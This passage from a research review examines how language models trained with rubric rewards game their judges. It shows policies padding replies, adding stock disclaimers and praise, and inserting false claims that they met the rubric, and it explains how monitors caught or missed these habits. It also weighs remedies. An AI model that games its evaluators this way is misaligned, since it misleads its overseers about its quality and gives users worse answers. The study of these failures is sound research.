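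On ordinary conversation, the checklist's lead over general criteria depends on style and length. After corrections for these, training with the checklist scores half a point higher than training with general criteria on Arena-Hard and 1.6 points lower on AlpacaEval. Training with Skywork, a conventional reward model that uses no checklist, produced higher scores than the checklist on both benchmarks, with and without the corrections, but it made the policy worse on FollowBench.

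Specific criteria therefore helped most where users had set explicit requirements. On FollowBench, the largest improvement was on content constraints, such as asking the model to consider inflation when it answers a question about interest rates. Scores on these rose from 60.0% to 66.4%. Some of the advantage comes from the programs, since the FollowBench score fell to 73.8 without them.

The method also keeps one general criterion. In early experiments, models trained on checklists sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. An overview can touch on every checklist item for almost any request, so it is a formulaic way to satisfy specific criteria. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore added the same item to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. It covers whether the reply addresses the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and whether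 its tone suits the context.

In the translation example, this universal item would carry a third of the total weight. The reported gains were therefore obtained with specific criteria plus a heavily weighted general one, and none of the main comparisons removes the general one. The paper reports no count of overviews before and after the change and no other measure of repetition.

### Telling excellent replies from good ones

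As a policy improves, the judge spends more of its time comparing good replies with other good replies. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a rubric's accuracy among these best replies matters far more than its accuracy elsewhere. Their argument starts from a standard result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the ideal trained policy is

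$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The exponential shifts probability sharply towards the replies with the highest rewards. Suppose the starting model's replies have rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The best-scoring tenth of those replies then makes up 63% of what the trained policy writes, and the worst-scoring half makes up less than 1%. Misranking poor replies therefore has little effect, because the policy has almost stopped writing them, but misranking the best ones makes the policy converge on the wrong replies. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reward that ranks only the top 10% correctly comes close to the ideal result once the policy has moved moderately far from the starting model.

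Ordinary rubrics often fail to separate the best replies because they give them the same score. One of the paper's prompts describes a girl with pain at the inner corner of the eye, chills and double vision. Two replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro both diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20 on a rubric that GPT-4.1 had written from the prompt. GPT-4.1 then compared the two replies and revised the rubric based on their differences. The new version requires a reply to mention urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only the first reply did. It also gives a point for noting that other nerves may be affected. The scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

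The full method repeats this step. It scores a pool of candidate replies with the revised rubric, takes the two highest-scoring replies as the next pair, and has GPT-4.1 revise the rubric again. To test the method, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on rubrics from different stages of refinement. GPT-4.1 then compared each trained model's replies with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

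| How GPT-4.1 wrote the rubric | Wins, general prompts | Wins, health | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 31.3 | 21.7 | 30.0 |
| After one pair from a weaker model | 33.5 | 22.4 | 29.1 |
| After one pair from a stronger model | 36.8 | 26.5 | 31.6 |
| After four pairs from a stronger model | 38.7 | 31.4 | 33.5 |
| After four pairs from 16 leading models | 39.7 | 34.4 | 35.1 |

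Every rubric in this experiment is prompt-specific, so the experiment can't compare them with general ones. It does show that writing a rubric for each prompt is not enough to beat a conventional reward model. One trained on GPT-4.1's preferences between the policy's own replies won 26.8% of the health comparisons, against 21.7% for the unrefined rubrics.

The win rates are partly circular, because GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and chose the winners. Zhang and colleagues used one model for both tasks so that disagreements between two models could not explain the results. The HealthBench score is a more independent check, and it also rose, by 5 points. The refined rubrics were still imperfect. Among pairs of strong replies, the unrefined rubrics scored the one that GPT-4.1 preferred higher 40.3% of the time, and the most refined version did so 47.9% of the time, with ties counted as errors.

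Refinement also delayed over-optimisation, where more training makes a policy worse. In longer runs on health and finance prompts, policies trained on unrefined rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, peaked early and declined quickly in both win rate and benchmark score. Policies trained on the most refined rubrics maintained their performance much longer before declining.

None of this implies more varied replies. In the theoretical model, how far a policy moves from its starting point depends on $\beta$, not on how accurate the reward is. A better rubric changes which replies the policy concentrates on, but doesn't make it concentrate less. Breaking ties can even narrow the range of replies to a given prompt. Both answers about the blood clot earned the same reward before the refinement, but one earned more afterwards, so training pushes the policy towards that answer.

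The method is also likely to miss habits that both replies share, because GPT-4.1 bases its criteria on the differences between them. If two leading models both answer the message about the missed funeral by validating the guilt, reassuring the user and suggesting a ritual, comparing their replies won't expose that template, even if the details differ. Drawing the replies from 16 models helps only if at least one reply avoids the habit and still earns one of the two highest scores.

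### General criteria in specific rubrics

The rubrics printed in these papers mix general and specific criteria, like the large collections described earlier. One checklist from Viswanathan and colleagues concerns how dyspraxia, a coordination disorder, affects incident command in the fire service. Two of its five items mention dyspraxia. The other three are about whether the text flows logically, omits irrelevant information and is concise, and they carry 57% of the weight. Adding the universal item would raise the share for general criteria to 65%.

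The refined rubric for the blood clot prompt gives two points for a medical disclaimer or advice to seek care immediately. Neither strong reply earned these points, but a policy could earn them by adding one stock sentence.

Refining a rubric does not necessarily remove such criteria. When Zhang and colleagues had a model classify the changes made to the health rubrics, the most common type, at 16.7%, required explicit statements, justifications or declarations. In the blood-clot rubric, a criterion for stating that the condition is an emergency was changed to require stating it explicitly. Changes that introduced penalties made up 6.6%. Zhang and colleagues say their rubrics test concrete capabilities rather than superficial style, and most of their examples support this. But one criterion requires a clear separation between diagnosis, reasoning, alternative diagnoses and disclaimers, a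 layout that would fit nearly every diagnostic question.

Gunjal and colleagues' instructions to the rubric writer could have a similar effect. When a question calls for a definite choice, they suggest a criterion for including the sentence "The final answer is (B)", with the appropriate letter. When reasoning should come first, they suggest one for explaining before answering. If the rubric writer follows these suggestions, thousands of separately written rubrics will reward the same closing sentence and the same order.

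These single examples can't show how much of the total reward comes from such criteria. But they do mean that comparing "general" with "prompt-specific" rubrics usually involves comparing general criteria alone with a mixture of general and prompt-specific ones.

### Can a higher score stand in for less repetition?

These benchmarks score each reply on its own, as the judges described earlier do, so a model can use the same formula in every reply without losing points, as long as the formula suits each prompt well enough.

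A policy can't satisfy more of the constraints in FollowBench, or name more diagnoses correctly, by sending everyone the same text. But it can still give every patient an answer that names the diagnosis, ties each symptom to a mechanism, calls for a scan, gives the treatment, lists the alternatives and ends with a disclaimer, in that order. Such an answer would earn most of the points for the blood clot, and with the facts changed it would probably do well for a brain tumour. This may be a sensible way to answer medical questions, but a bereaved person and a student who has failed an exam have more reason to object to receiving the same sequence of tactics.

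An overall score can also rise while replies read worse. In *InfiMed-ORBIT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with four billion parameters on about 2,000 medical conversations. A language model wrote a rubric for each conversation, using as examples similar cases and criteria retrieved from HealthBench, excluding the hard cases reserved for testing. The score on HealthBench-Hard rose from 7.0 to 27.5. Completeness rose from 0.8 to 38.1 and awareness of context from 0 to 16.8, but communication quality fell from 57.5 to 45.3. With 28,000 conversations, the overall score reached 37.3 and communication quality fell to 42.1.

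Communication quality doesn't measure repetition, and the study compares its policy with the untrained model, not with one trained on general criteria. Still, the total alone doesn't show the decline. Wang and colleagues also analysed how similar their rubrics were, and concluded that the policy had learned criteria suited to each case and did not rely on reusable patterns. This analysis addresses the question more directly than the other studies do, but varied rubrics don't guarantee varied replies. Later work found that policies can exploit prompt-specific rubrics too. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, for instance, ordinary rubric training cut a small model's score on HealthBench's physician-consensus criteria from 54.1 to 26.0.

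Some tests come closer to measuring whether a reply depends on its prompt. Fan and Yoon construct pairs of prompts that differ in one relevant fact, such as whether a patient is 40 or 60, and use them in training so that credit depends on that fact. An evaluator could use such pairs to check whether a policy's advice changes when it should. A template with a blank for the age could pass if its advice changed correctly, so the evaluator would also have to compare wording, layout and tactics across unrelated prompts. For health questions, this would require no new training method, because Gunjal and colleagues have already trained one policy on general criteria and another on prompt-specific ones, using the same scoring method, and tested both on the same 1,000 conversations. The replies still need to be compared with each other.

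## How do models game rubrics written for a single prompt?

A model can earn undeserved marks on a prompt-specific rubric in two ways. The judge may credit a criterion that the reply doesn't meet, or the reply may meet the criteria and still be poor because the rubric leaves out something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured the two problems separately.

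The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using rubrics from RubricHub for about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. They trained the model twice in each field, changing only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) supplied the reference score. On the model's replies before GRPO training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92.1% in both fields.

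### Credit that the panel rejects

Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test prompts. The researchers picked out the criteria that the training judge credited at that point but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members reject:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

The sums run over every criterion of every test prompt. $N_k$ is 1 if the training judge has newly credited criterion $k$, and $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 10 and the whole panel rejects criteria that make up 4 of that, the rate is 0.4.

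With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, did no better when trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge. Their rates also started near 39% and rose about 25 points.

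Random mistakes by the judge could raise the rate even if the policy learned no new way to game the judge, but they would not keep pushing the training score up. A judge that makes random mistakes will newly credit some unmet criteria at every checkpoint, and these make up more of the new credits once the policy stops improving. In medicine, however, the weak judge's score rose almost to the end of training, while the panel's score climbed from 24.6% to 37.9% and then slipped to 36.0%. HealthBench scores, which came from a different judge, also rose and then fell. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% and finished at 31.6%.

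The panel makes mistakes too. The researchers compared each judge with human experts on about 3,200 medical verdicts, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement that weights passes and fails equally. The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, the strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80.2, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. These verdicts concerned other rubrics and other models' replies, but they suggest that the strong judge was about as reliable as any one member of the panel. Some of the credits the panel rejected in the strong judge's runs may therefore reflect different readings of a criterion rather than exploitation.

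The policy could have written much better replies than it did. With the rubric in its prompt, even the untrained model scored 75% in medicine and 65% in science when the panel graded it. Without the rubric in their prompts, the policies trained with the weak judge never scored above 38% in medicine or 36% in science.

Mahmoud and colleagues turned this difference into a warning sign that needs no panel, the self-internalization gap. They have the policy write replies with the rubric in view, then compare the probability it assigns to those replies with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the policy learns to write such replies unaided. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, and in all four runs it was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked. A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training, but not to identify which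 habits the policy has learned.

### Three kinds of near miss

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit and the whole panel refused it. GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations and wrote a sentence on why each mistake happened, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into three types. The table gives each type's share of the cases and illustrates the type with the message about the missed funeral. The criteria and replies in the table were made up for this report.

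| The judge's mistake | Share | Criterion | Sentence that wrongly earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Addresses the guilt and says the refusal was out of the user's hands | "It's natural to feel guilty about this." |
| Treats something implied as stated | 34.6% | States that the user tried to attend | "I'm sorry the visa didn't come through." |
| Accepts the right topic without the right claim | 29.4% | Treats the visa refusal as the cause of the absence | "Visa problems are so stressful at a time like this." |

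The most common specific mistake, at 32.9% of cases, was to accept a two-part criterion when the response met only half of it, although the judge's instructions were to reject a criterion if any part was missing. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions with both judges, in both fields and throughout training. A better judge therefore gives the policy fewer mistakes to exploit, but they are of the same kinds.

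These mistakes make specific criteria much easier to meet. Each sentence in the table mentions one detail from the message or its likely rubric and adds little to it. A policy could write such sentences for any user by naming the most prominent emotion or obstacle. It would not have to work out how the visa refusal, the absence and the guilt are connected, which is what the specific rubric was supposed to reward.

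### Better marks for worse answers

Even if the judge made no mistakes, the rubric would still have faults. To look for them, Mahmoud and colleagues compared replies from the medical policy trained with the strong judge with the untrained model's replies on 500 prompts. The three models on the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% when they judged without it.

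The judges without the rubric also rated both models from 1 to 7 on several dimensions. The last column gives the change for the same policy on HealthBench prompts.

| Dimension | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
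| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Only completeness clearly improved. The overall rating fell in all four runs, but it fell less with the strong judge. By GPT-5.4's ratings, it fell 2.26 points in medicine with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one.

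The setup of the rubric-free comparison probably favoured the untrained model. The judges didn't see the rubric, but they were instructed to rate conciseness as one of five dimensions before giving an overall score, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness also counts errors, not their frequency, so a reply three times as long can lose points without being any less reliable per claim. No human readers compared the two models. Still, a drop of almost three points in conciseness is hard to attribute to the instructions alone, since the average reply grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

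### How disclaimers and padding earn reward

The rubrics may explain why the replies are longer. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria from the 500 medical prompts by what the judge has to check. Criteria that check whether something is present carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check whether something is absent carried only 8.6%. The rest fitted neither group. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble.

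The next table shows how much of each category's weight the replies earned before and after training.

| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific claim | 49.4 | 21.1 | 33.7 |
| Lists several items | 17.9 | 28.0 | 46.1 |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3 | 35.0 | 58.4 |
| Contains a safety disclaimer | 8.4 | 25.6 | 60.4 |
| Follows a style, such as plain language | 11.3 | 54.2 | 59.9 |
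| **All presence-based criteria** | **90.2** | **27.6** | **42.5** |
| Is free of factual errors | 3.6 | 36.2 | 39.1 |
| Leaves out something unwanted | 5.0 | 59.4 | 53.0 |
| **All absence-based criteria** | **8.6** | **51.6** | **49.6** |

Among the content criteria, the policy gained most on those easiest to meet with reusable text. Its success rose by 35 points on disclaimers and by 23 on mentioning a topic, but by only about 13 on specific claims. When each gain is multiplied by its weight, disclaimers account for a little over a fifth of the total improvement, though they have only 8.4% of the weight. The judges without the rubric didn't rate the replies as any safer.

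Specific claims supplied nearly half of the improvement because they carry so much weight. The policy therefore learned a good deal of prompt-specific content as well as boilerplate. But under a weighted average, points for either can make up for points missed on the other. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out that a reply can miss a critical criterion and recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones.

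The researchers also tracked replies to each prompt through training. Replies to the same prompt that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more claims (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of claims that were incorrect was almost uncorrelated with the number of these criteria met (−0.01). This looks more like padding, in which extra claims bring extra errors, than a decline in the model's factual accuracy. Meeting absence-based criteria was unrelated to length.

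Mahmoud and colleagues call this part of their work correlational. Length and rubric scores both rose during training, and anything else that changed over the same period could produce the same pattern. To establish the cause, they suggest training with different weights, added criteria against particular faults, or rubrics revised during the run. They also trained each configuration only once.

### Preferences planted in the judge

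Ordinary judges have many unlisted preferences, so it is hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by planting a known preference. Its test environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. One scores the reply against the rubric. The other checks only for the planted feature and adds 0.5 to the reward if it finds it.

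Researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on an instruction-following dataset and on health conversations from HealthBench. In each run, they planted one preference by adding a reward bonus for replies with a particular feature. They counted hacking as starting at the step when the bonus had clearly raised the average reward and the feature had become common among the top-scoring replies.

| Planted preference | Step at which hacking began, instructions | Step at which hacking began, health |
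|---|---|---|
| Particular words or phrases | 116 | 91 |
| Blessings and warm closing remarks | did not begin | 68 |
| A fixed format | 301 | did not begin |
| Praise for the reply itself | 478 | 460 |

The policy exploited six of the eight planted preferences. In one health run, it began ending replies with an invitation to "feel free" to ask more, and in one instruction run, it filled replies with forms of the word "empower". In the health run with planted phrases, the share of top-scoring replies containing them rose from 20% to 60% in 18 training steps. The fixed format spread much more slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. Even when asked for this format, the untrained model produced it in only 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other three features.

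Wang and colleagues explain when the policy began earning each bonus by how often the rewarded feature occurred in successful replies during the first 60 steps. Warm closings were about as common in successful health replies as in unsuccessful ones, so ordinary training did not discourage them before the policy began earning the bonus. Praise for the reply itself was more common in unsuccessful replies, and the policy began earning that bonus much later. The order of starting times within each dataset fits this explanation, but each dataset has only three runs.

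These step counts don't show how quickly a policy would find a real judge's preferences. A bonus of 0.5 is half of a perfect rubric score, which is a lot for a closing phrase. With a bonus of 0.3, hacking in the health run with planted phrases began at step 133 instead of 91.

HealthBench's conversation-specific rubrics didn't prevent the stock phrases, because the judge rewarded them on every prompt. The habit was hard to notice from test scores. On Arena-Hard, the policy with planted phrases scored 10.5 and the one with warm closings scored 10.7, compared with 10.6 for a policy trained without any planted preference. On HealthBench, both scored 3 to 4 points lower than the policy without a planted preference.

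Other models had similar difficulty detecting the hacking. Monitors that read a few sampled replies from each stage of training, without comparing the stages, missed it in all three health runs where it occurred. An agent that could compare early replies with late ones and count recurring phrases detected it in all six runs.

### A fixed frame filled with details

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a result close to the fill-in-the-blank template described earlier. Using science prompts and rubrics from RubricHub, the researchers first trained a small model to imitate answers that a larger model had written with access to the rubric, then trained the small model with GRPO.

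One task was to derive a probability distribution for particles that must stay a minimum distance apart. The policy wrote that its answer presented the combinatorial count, then the partition function, then a derivation of the final distribution. It also wrote that "The answer is at least 7000 words long" and that it met the rubric's criteria. The judge gave this reply a perfect score. A differently trained policy that wrote out equations for the problem got 0.65.

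The reply names items that would fit few other tasks, but the announcement around them would work for any derivation. By step 600, a search for such claims about the reply's own correctness, structure or length flagged 75.2% of the policy's replies. When the researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged replies, with an instruction not to give credit for claims alone, the policy's average score fell from 0.83 to 0.40.

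That trick depends on the judge's mistakes, but a frame can also meet specific criteria without them. For example, a model could reply to the user who missed the funeral: "It makes sense to feel guilty about missing the funeral. The visa refusal kept you away, and you didn't choose it. You could light a candle for him tonight." This reply addresses the guilt, treats the refusal as the cause and suggests a way to mark the death from abroad. It scores 1.00 on the prompt-specific rubric given at the start, higher than Reply B's 0.83.

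Another user has missed her sister's wedding. The policy writes: "It makes sense to feel sad about missing the wedding. The cancelled flight kept you away, and you didn't choose it. You could call your sister tonight." This reply would probably also get full marks on a rubric written for her message. A stronger judge wouldn't mark either reply down, because each one meets its criteria. A criterion requiring the absence of false statements or irrelevant material wouldn't help, since the replies contain neither.

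Such a frame would also accumulate reward across prompts, as a stock phrase does. In the earlier example of a hundred prompts, the stock acknowledgement earned a total of 20. If a three-sentence frame met three of the four specific criteria on every prompt, it would earn 60. The policy would need to learn only once how to copy the right details into the blanks.

Applying these results to the funeral message is an inference, because none of the experiments trained a policy on rubrics for emotional support. Researchers have measured templates in supportive replies, but in separate work. The experiments also didn't test whether a policy trained on specific criteria repeats itself more or less than one trained on general criteria, so they can't show that finer rubrics cause relocation.

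These experiments show that a policy trained on prompt-specific rubrics can acquire new habits that recur across prompts. In the medical experiment, many more replies met the criteria for a disclaimer after training than before. This suggests that one tactic had become more common, although nobody counted how often the wording or the order of tactics recurred. The science policy that described its answers instead of giving them is a clearer case, because the researchers searched directly for the repeated language. But the rubrics did not make this habit inevitable. *OPD Before RL* also had another policy write its own replies while a larger model that could see the rubric guided each next word. After that policy was trained with GRPO on the same rubrics, the search flagged only 1.7% of its replies.

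## Do weights, penalties and joint scoring prevent it?

If a model pads its replies or copies details into a fixed template, its developer can keep the criteria and change how they count toward the score. In a weighted sum, a reply can miss an essential criterion and make up the points on easy ones. Developers have tried to limit this by scoring criteria jointly, penalizing padding and known tricks, and adjusting the weights.

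### How easy criteria make up for an essential one

Suppose the rubric for the message about the missed funeral has six criteria. Reply B, from the earlier example, is: "You may feel you let him down by not standing at the grave. You did try to get there, and a consulate turned you away." Reply C is new: "I'm so sorry for your loss. It was the visa refusal that kept you away. You could light a candle for him tonight. Grief takes time, and I'm here if you want to talk."

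| Criterion | Weight | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses the guilt of having been absent | 3 | yes | no |
| Treats the visa refusal as the cause of the absence | 2 | yes | yes |
| Suggests a way to mark the death from abroad | 1 | no | yes |
| Expresses condolences | 1 | no | yes |
| Offers further support | 1 | no | yes |
| Says that grief takes time | 1 | no | yes |
| **Weighted sum** | **9** | **0.56** | **0.67** |

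Reply C does not address the guilt and still scores highest. Raising the weight of the guilt criterion to 5 puts Reply B ahead, by 7/11 to 6/11. But two more easy criteria that only Reply C meets would put it back in the lead, and medical rubrics used in training often have 20 to 30 criteria.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured this effect before training any model. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the reply must not bury the referral in verbose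 text.

Importance weights also don't reliably improve accuracy. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) compared a benchmark's official weights with equal weights in ten settings. The official weights lowered accuracy in four and made no difference in two. A criterion's effect on a comparison depends on both its weight and how much the replies' scores on it differ, so a heavily weighted criterion with nearly equal scores can matter less than a lightly weighted one with very different scores.

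### Scoring criteria together

The remedy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which the paper calls ProRubric, makes criteria count in groups. Before training, a language model sorts each prompt's criteria into two to five groups. A group earns its combined weight only if the reply complies with every criterion in it:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, $W_k$ is their total weight, and $q_i$ is 1 if the reply meets criterion $i$ and 0 if not. In the funeral example, the guilt and the visa refusal could form one group with a weight of 5, and the four easy criteria another with a weight of 4. Reply B still scores 5/9 (0.56), but Reply C drops to 4/9 (0.44) because mentioning the visa refusal earns no credit unless the reply also meets the guilt criterion.

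The language model also rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a failure clause. The clause names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that makes a reply fail the group whatever else it contains. The judge reads the description and gives one verdict for the whole group.

To find out which of these changes matters, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts three times with each of several rewards. In the table, coverage is the HealthBench score on the criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on the physician-consensus criteria, which the researchers kept out of training.

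| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
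| Rewritten groups, most failure clauses removed | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |

Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help, even though the researchers also set the weights of formatting and duplicate criteria to zero. Shorter answers hardly helped either. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and having the judge read the whole list and give one score recovered slightly more. Partial credit worked about as well as the all-or-nothing rule, so the gain doesn't seem to come from strictness within a group. In all the successful versions, no criterion earns a reward by itself. Gunjal and colleagues had also got their best results when the judge read the whole list at once.

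Joint scoring reduced the damage but didn't undo it. Appropriateness remained 17 points below the untrained model's, and replies averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. The group scores are still added together, so extra material can still raise the total. When judges compared medical answers without a rubric, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80% of the pairs in which it had a clear preference, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 33%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had also written the groups, which may have biased it toward the trained model. However, appropriateness changed by less than two points when another model wrote the groups.

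In writing, training on the weighted sum did no such harm. It raised appropriateness by 16 points, and joint scoring added 2.5 points on WritingBench and 2.7 on a creative-writing test. In dialogue, the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 7 points, and the single overall score did better in all three runs. On Arena-Hard, the 4B model scored 18.6 with joint scoring and 17.3 with the sum, while the 8B model scored 28.6 and 24.8. According to the paper, scores on single benchmarks vary a lot between runs.

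None of these scores measures repetition across prompts. Joint scoring should weaken the incentive for an isolated stock phrase, so it may make wording less formulaic, but it could make tactics more so. If a group requires condolences, a ritual, an offer of support and a remark about time, a reply earns credit for the group only when all four appear, which creates an incentive to include all four in every reply. The medical groups follow the same phases from case to case: ruling out dangerous conditions, arranging tests and deciding where the patient should go. A policy could easily turn these phases into three standing headings, even though joint scoring doesn't prescribe a layout.

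*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a harsher rule for questions about images: a reply that fails any criterion labeled essential scores 0. Reply C would score 0 if addressing the guilt were essential. The reward also falls to zero when a reply gets stuck in a repetition loop, but that rule only covers repetition within one reply. Models trained with this method beat ones trained only on checkable answers by 0.8 to 1.7 points across 15 benchmarks. The method includes several other changes, so the gain can't be credited to the rule about essential criteria.

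### Rewarding only what was needed

A reply can meet every essential criterion and still contain a lot of padding. A weighted sum measures coverage, which statisticians call recall, but not precision, which is how much of the reply was worth including. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, combine the two in a reward called FORK. A language model calculates precision as follows:

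1. It splits the reply into units of about one sentence and discards greetings, headings and transitions.
2. It matches the units to the criteria they help to meet. Each criterion has one credit, which its matching units share equally, so three sentences about the same point get a third of a credit each.
3. It sets a threshold of credit above which a unit counts as necessary, and separately checks whether each unit is factually correct.
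4. Precision, $P$, is the share of units that are both necessary and correct.

The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and coverage, $C$:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,C}{\beta^2 P + C}$$

A $\beta$ above 1 gives coverage more influence. In the funeral message example, Reply B has two sentences, both necessary, so its precision is 1. Its coverage under the original three-criterion rubric is 0.83, so its reward with $\beta = 1$ is 0.91.

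Suppose the policy adds: "You could light a candle for him tonight. Your feelings are completely valid. Grief has no timetable. Talking to someone can help. Remember to look after yourself." The first sentence meets the last criterion and raises coverage to 1.00, so coverage alone would favour the padded reply. The other four sentences meet no criteria, so precision falls to 3/7, or 0.43, and the reward falls to 0.60.

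The harmonic mean also limits how much a high score on either precision or coverage can offset a low score on the other. When Ryu and colleagues used a simple average instead, precision rose by 2 points but coverage fell by 6, because a policy could make up for omissions by being concise.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on RubricHub's medical prompts. GPT-5.4 graded the results and, without seeing the rubrics, compared each trained model's answers with the untrained model's. The table also includes three other rewards. FORK uses $\beta = 1$.

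| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Wins over untrained model | Length (characters) | Wins on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 | – |
| Weighted sum | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1 | 9,195 | 7.1 |
| Weighted sum plus two general criteria against padding and errors | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3 | 8,457 | 18.5 |
| Weighted sum, heavier absence-based criteria | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5 | 9,106 | 6.3 |
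| Overall preference over the untrained model | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4 | 3,584 | 71.6 |
| FORK | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0 | 3,533 | 74.1 |

FORK more than doubled precision and cut length by a factor of 2.6, but coverage fell by 3 points. With $\beta = 1.25$, coverage matched the weighted sum's and precision was 49.0. The paper's abstract reports that medical wins rose from 10.6% to 68.0%, but the 10.6% is for a method that adds criteria during training. The ordinary weighted sum won 3.1%.

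The win rates may partly reflect the judge's instructions, which came from the earlier study by Mahmoud and colleagues and probably favour concise answers. With different instructions, FORK still won 84.8% of the medical comparisons, but Ryu and colleagues didn't repeat that test for the weighted sum. Rewarding an overall preference, with no units or credits, produced nearly as many wins as FORK. FORK's clearer advantage is that it lost less coverage. On science prompts with $\beta = 1.25$, it won 61.5% of comparisons, against 38.6% for the weighted sum, but its coverage on ResearchQA was lower, at 58.9 compared with 64.4.

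FORK mainly affects wording, one of the three levels of formula, by discouraging stock sentences that serve no criterion. It doesn't discourage stock sentences that meet a general criterion, because they count as necessary. The model discards stock greetings and headings before counting, so FORK doesn't discourage those either and has little direct effect on layout.

It doesn't penalize a fixed order of tactics either. The earlier fill-in-the-blank reply names the guilt, blames the visa refusal and suggests lighting a candle. It has full coverage and no padding, so it scores 1.00, higher than Reply B's 0.91. A policy trained this way could write much shorter replies that resemble each other just as closely.

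### Penalties for known tricks

A developer who has seen a particular trick can write a criterion against it. He, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *AdvancedIF* while training Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions. Early in their experiments, the model inserted claims such as "all instructions are followed" into its replies, and the judge gave it undeserved marks. The researchers then added two criteria to every rubric. One requires a reply without artefacts such as long self-evaluation. The other requires a complete reply whose last sentence isn't cut off.

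These criteria are powerful because the reward is all-or-nothing. A reply gets 1 if it meets every criterion and 0 otherwise, so one sentence of self-praise reduces the reward to 0. In an equally weighted rubric of ten criteria, that sentence would lose only a tenth of the maximum reward, and the policy could make up for it by meeting other criteria.

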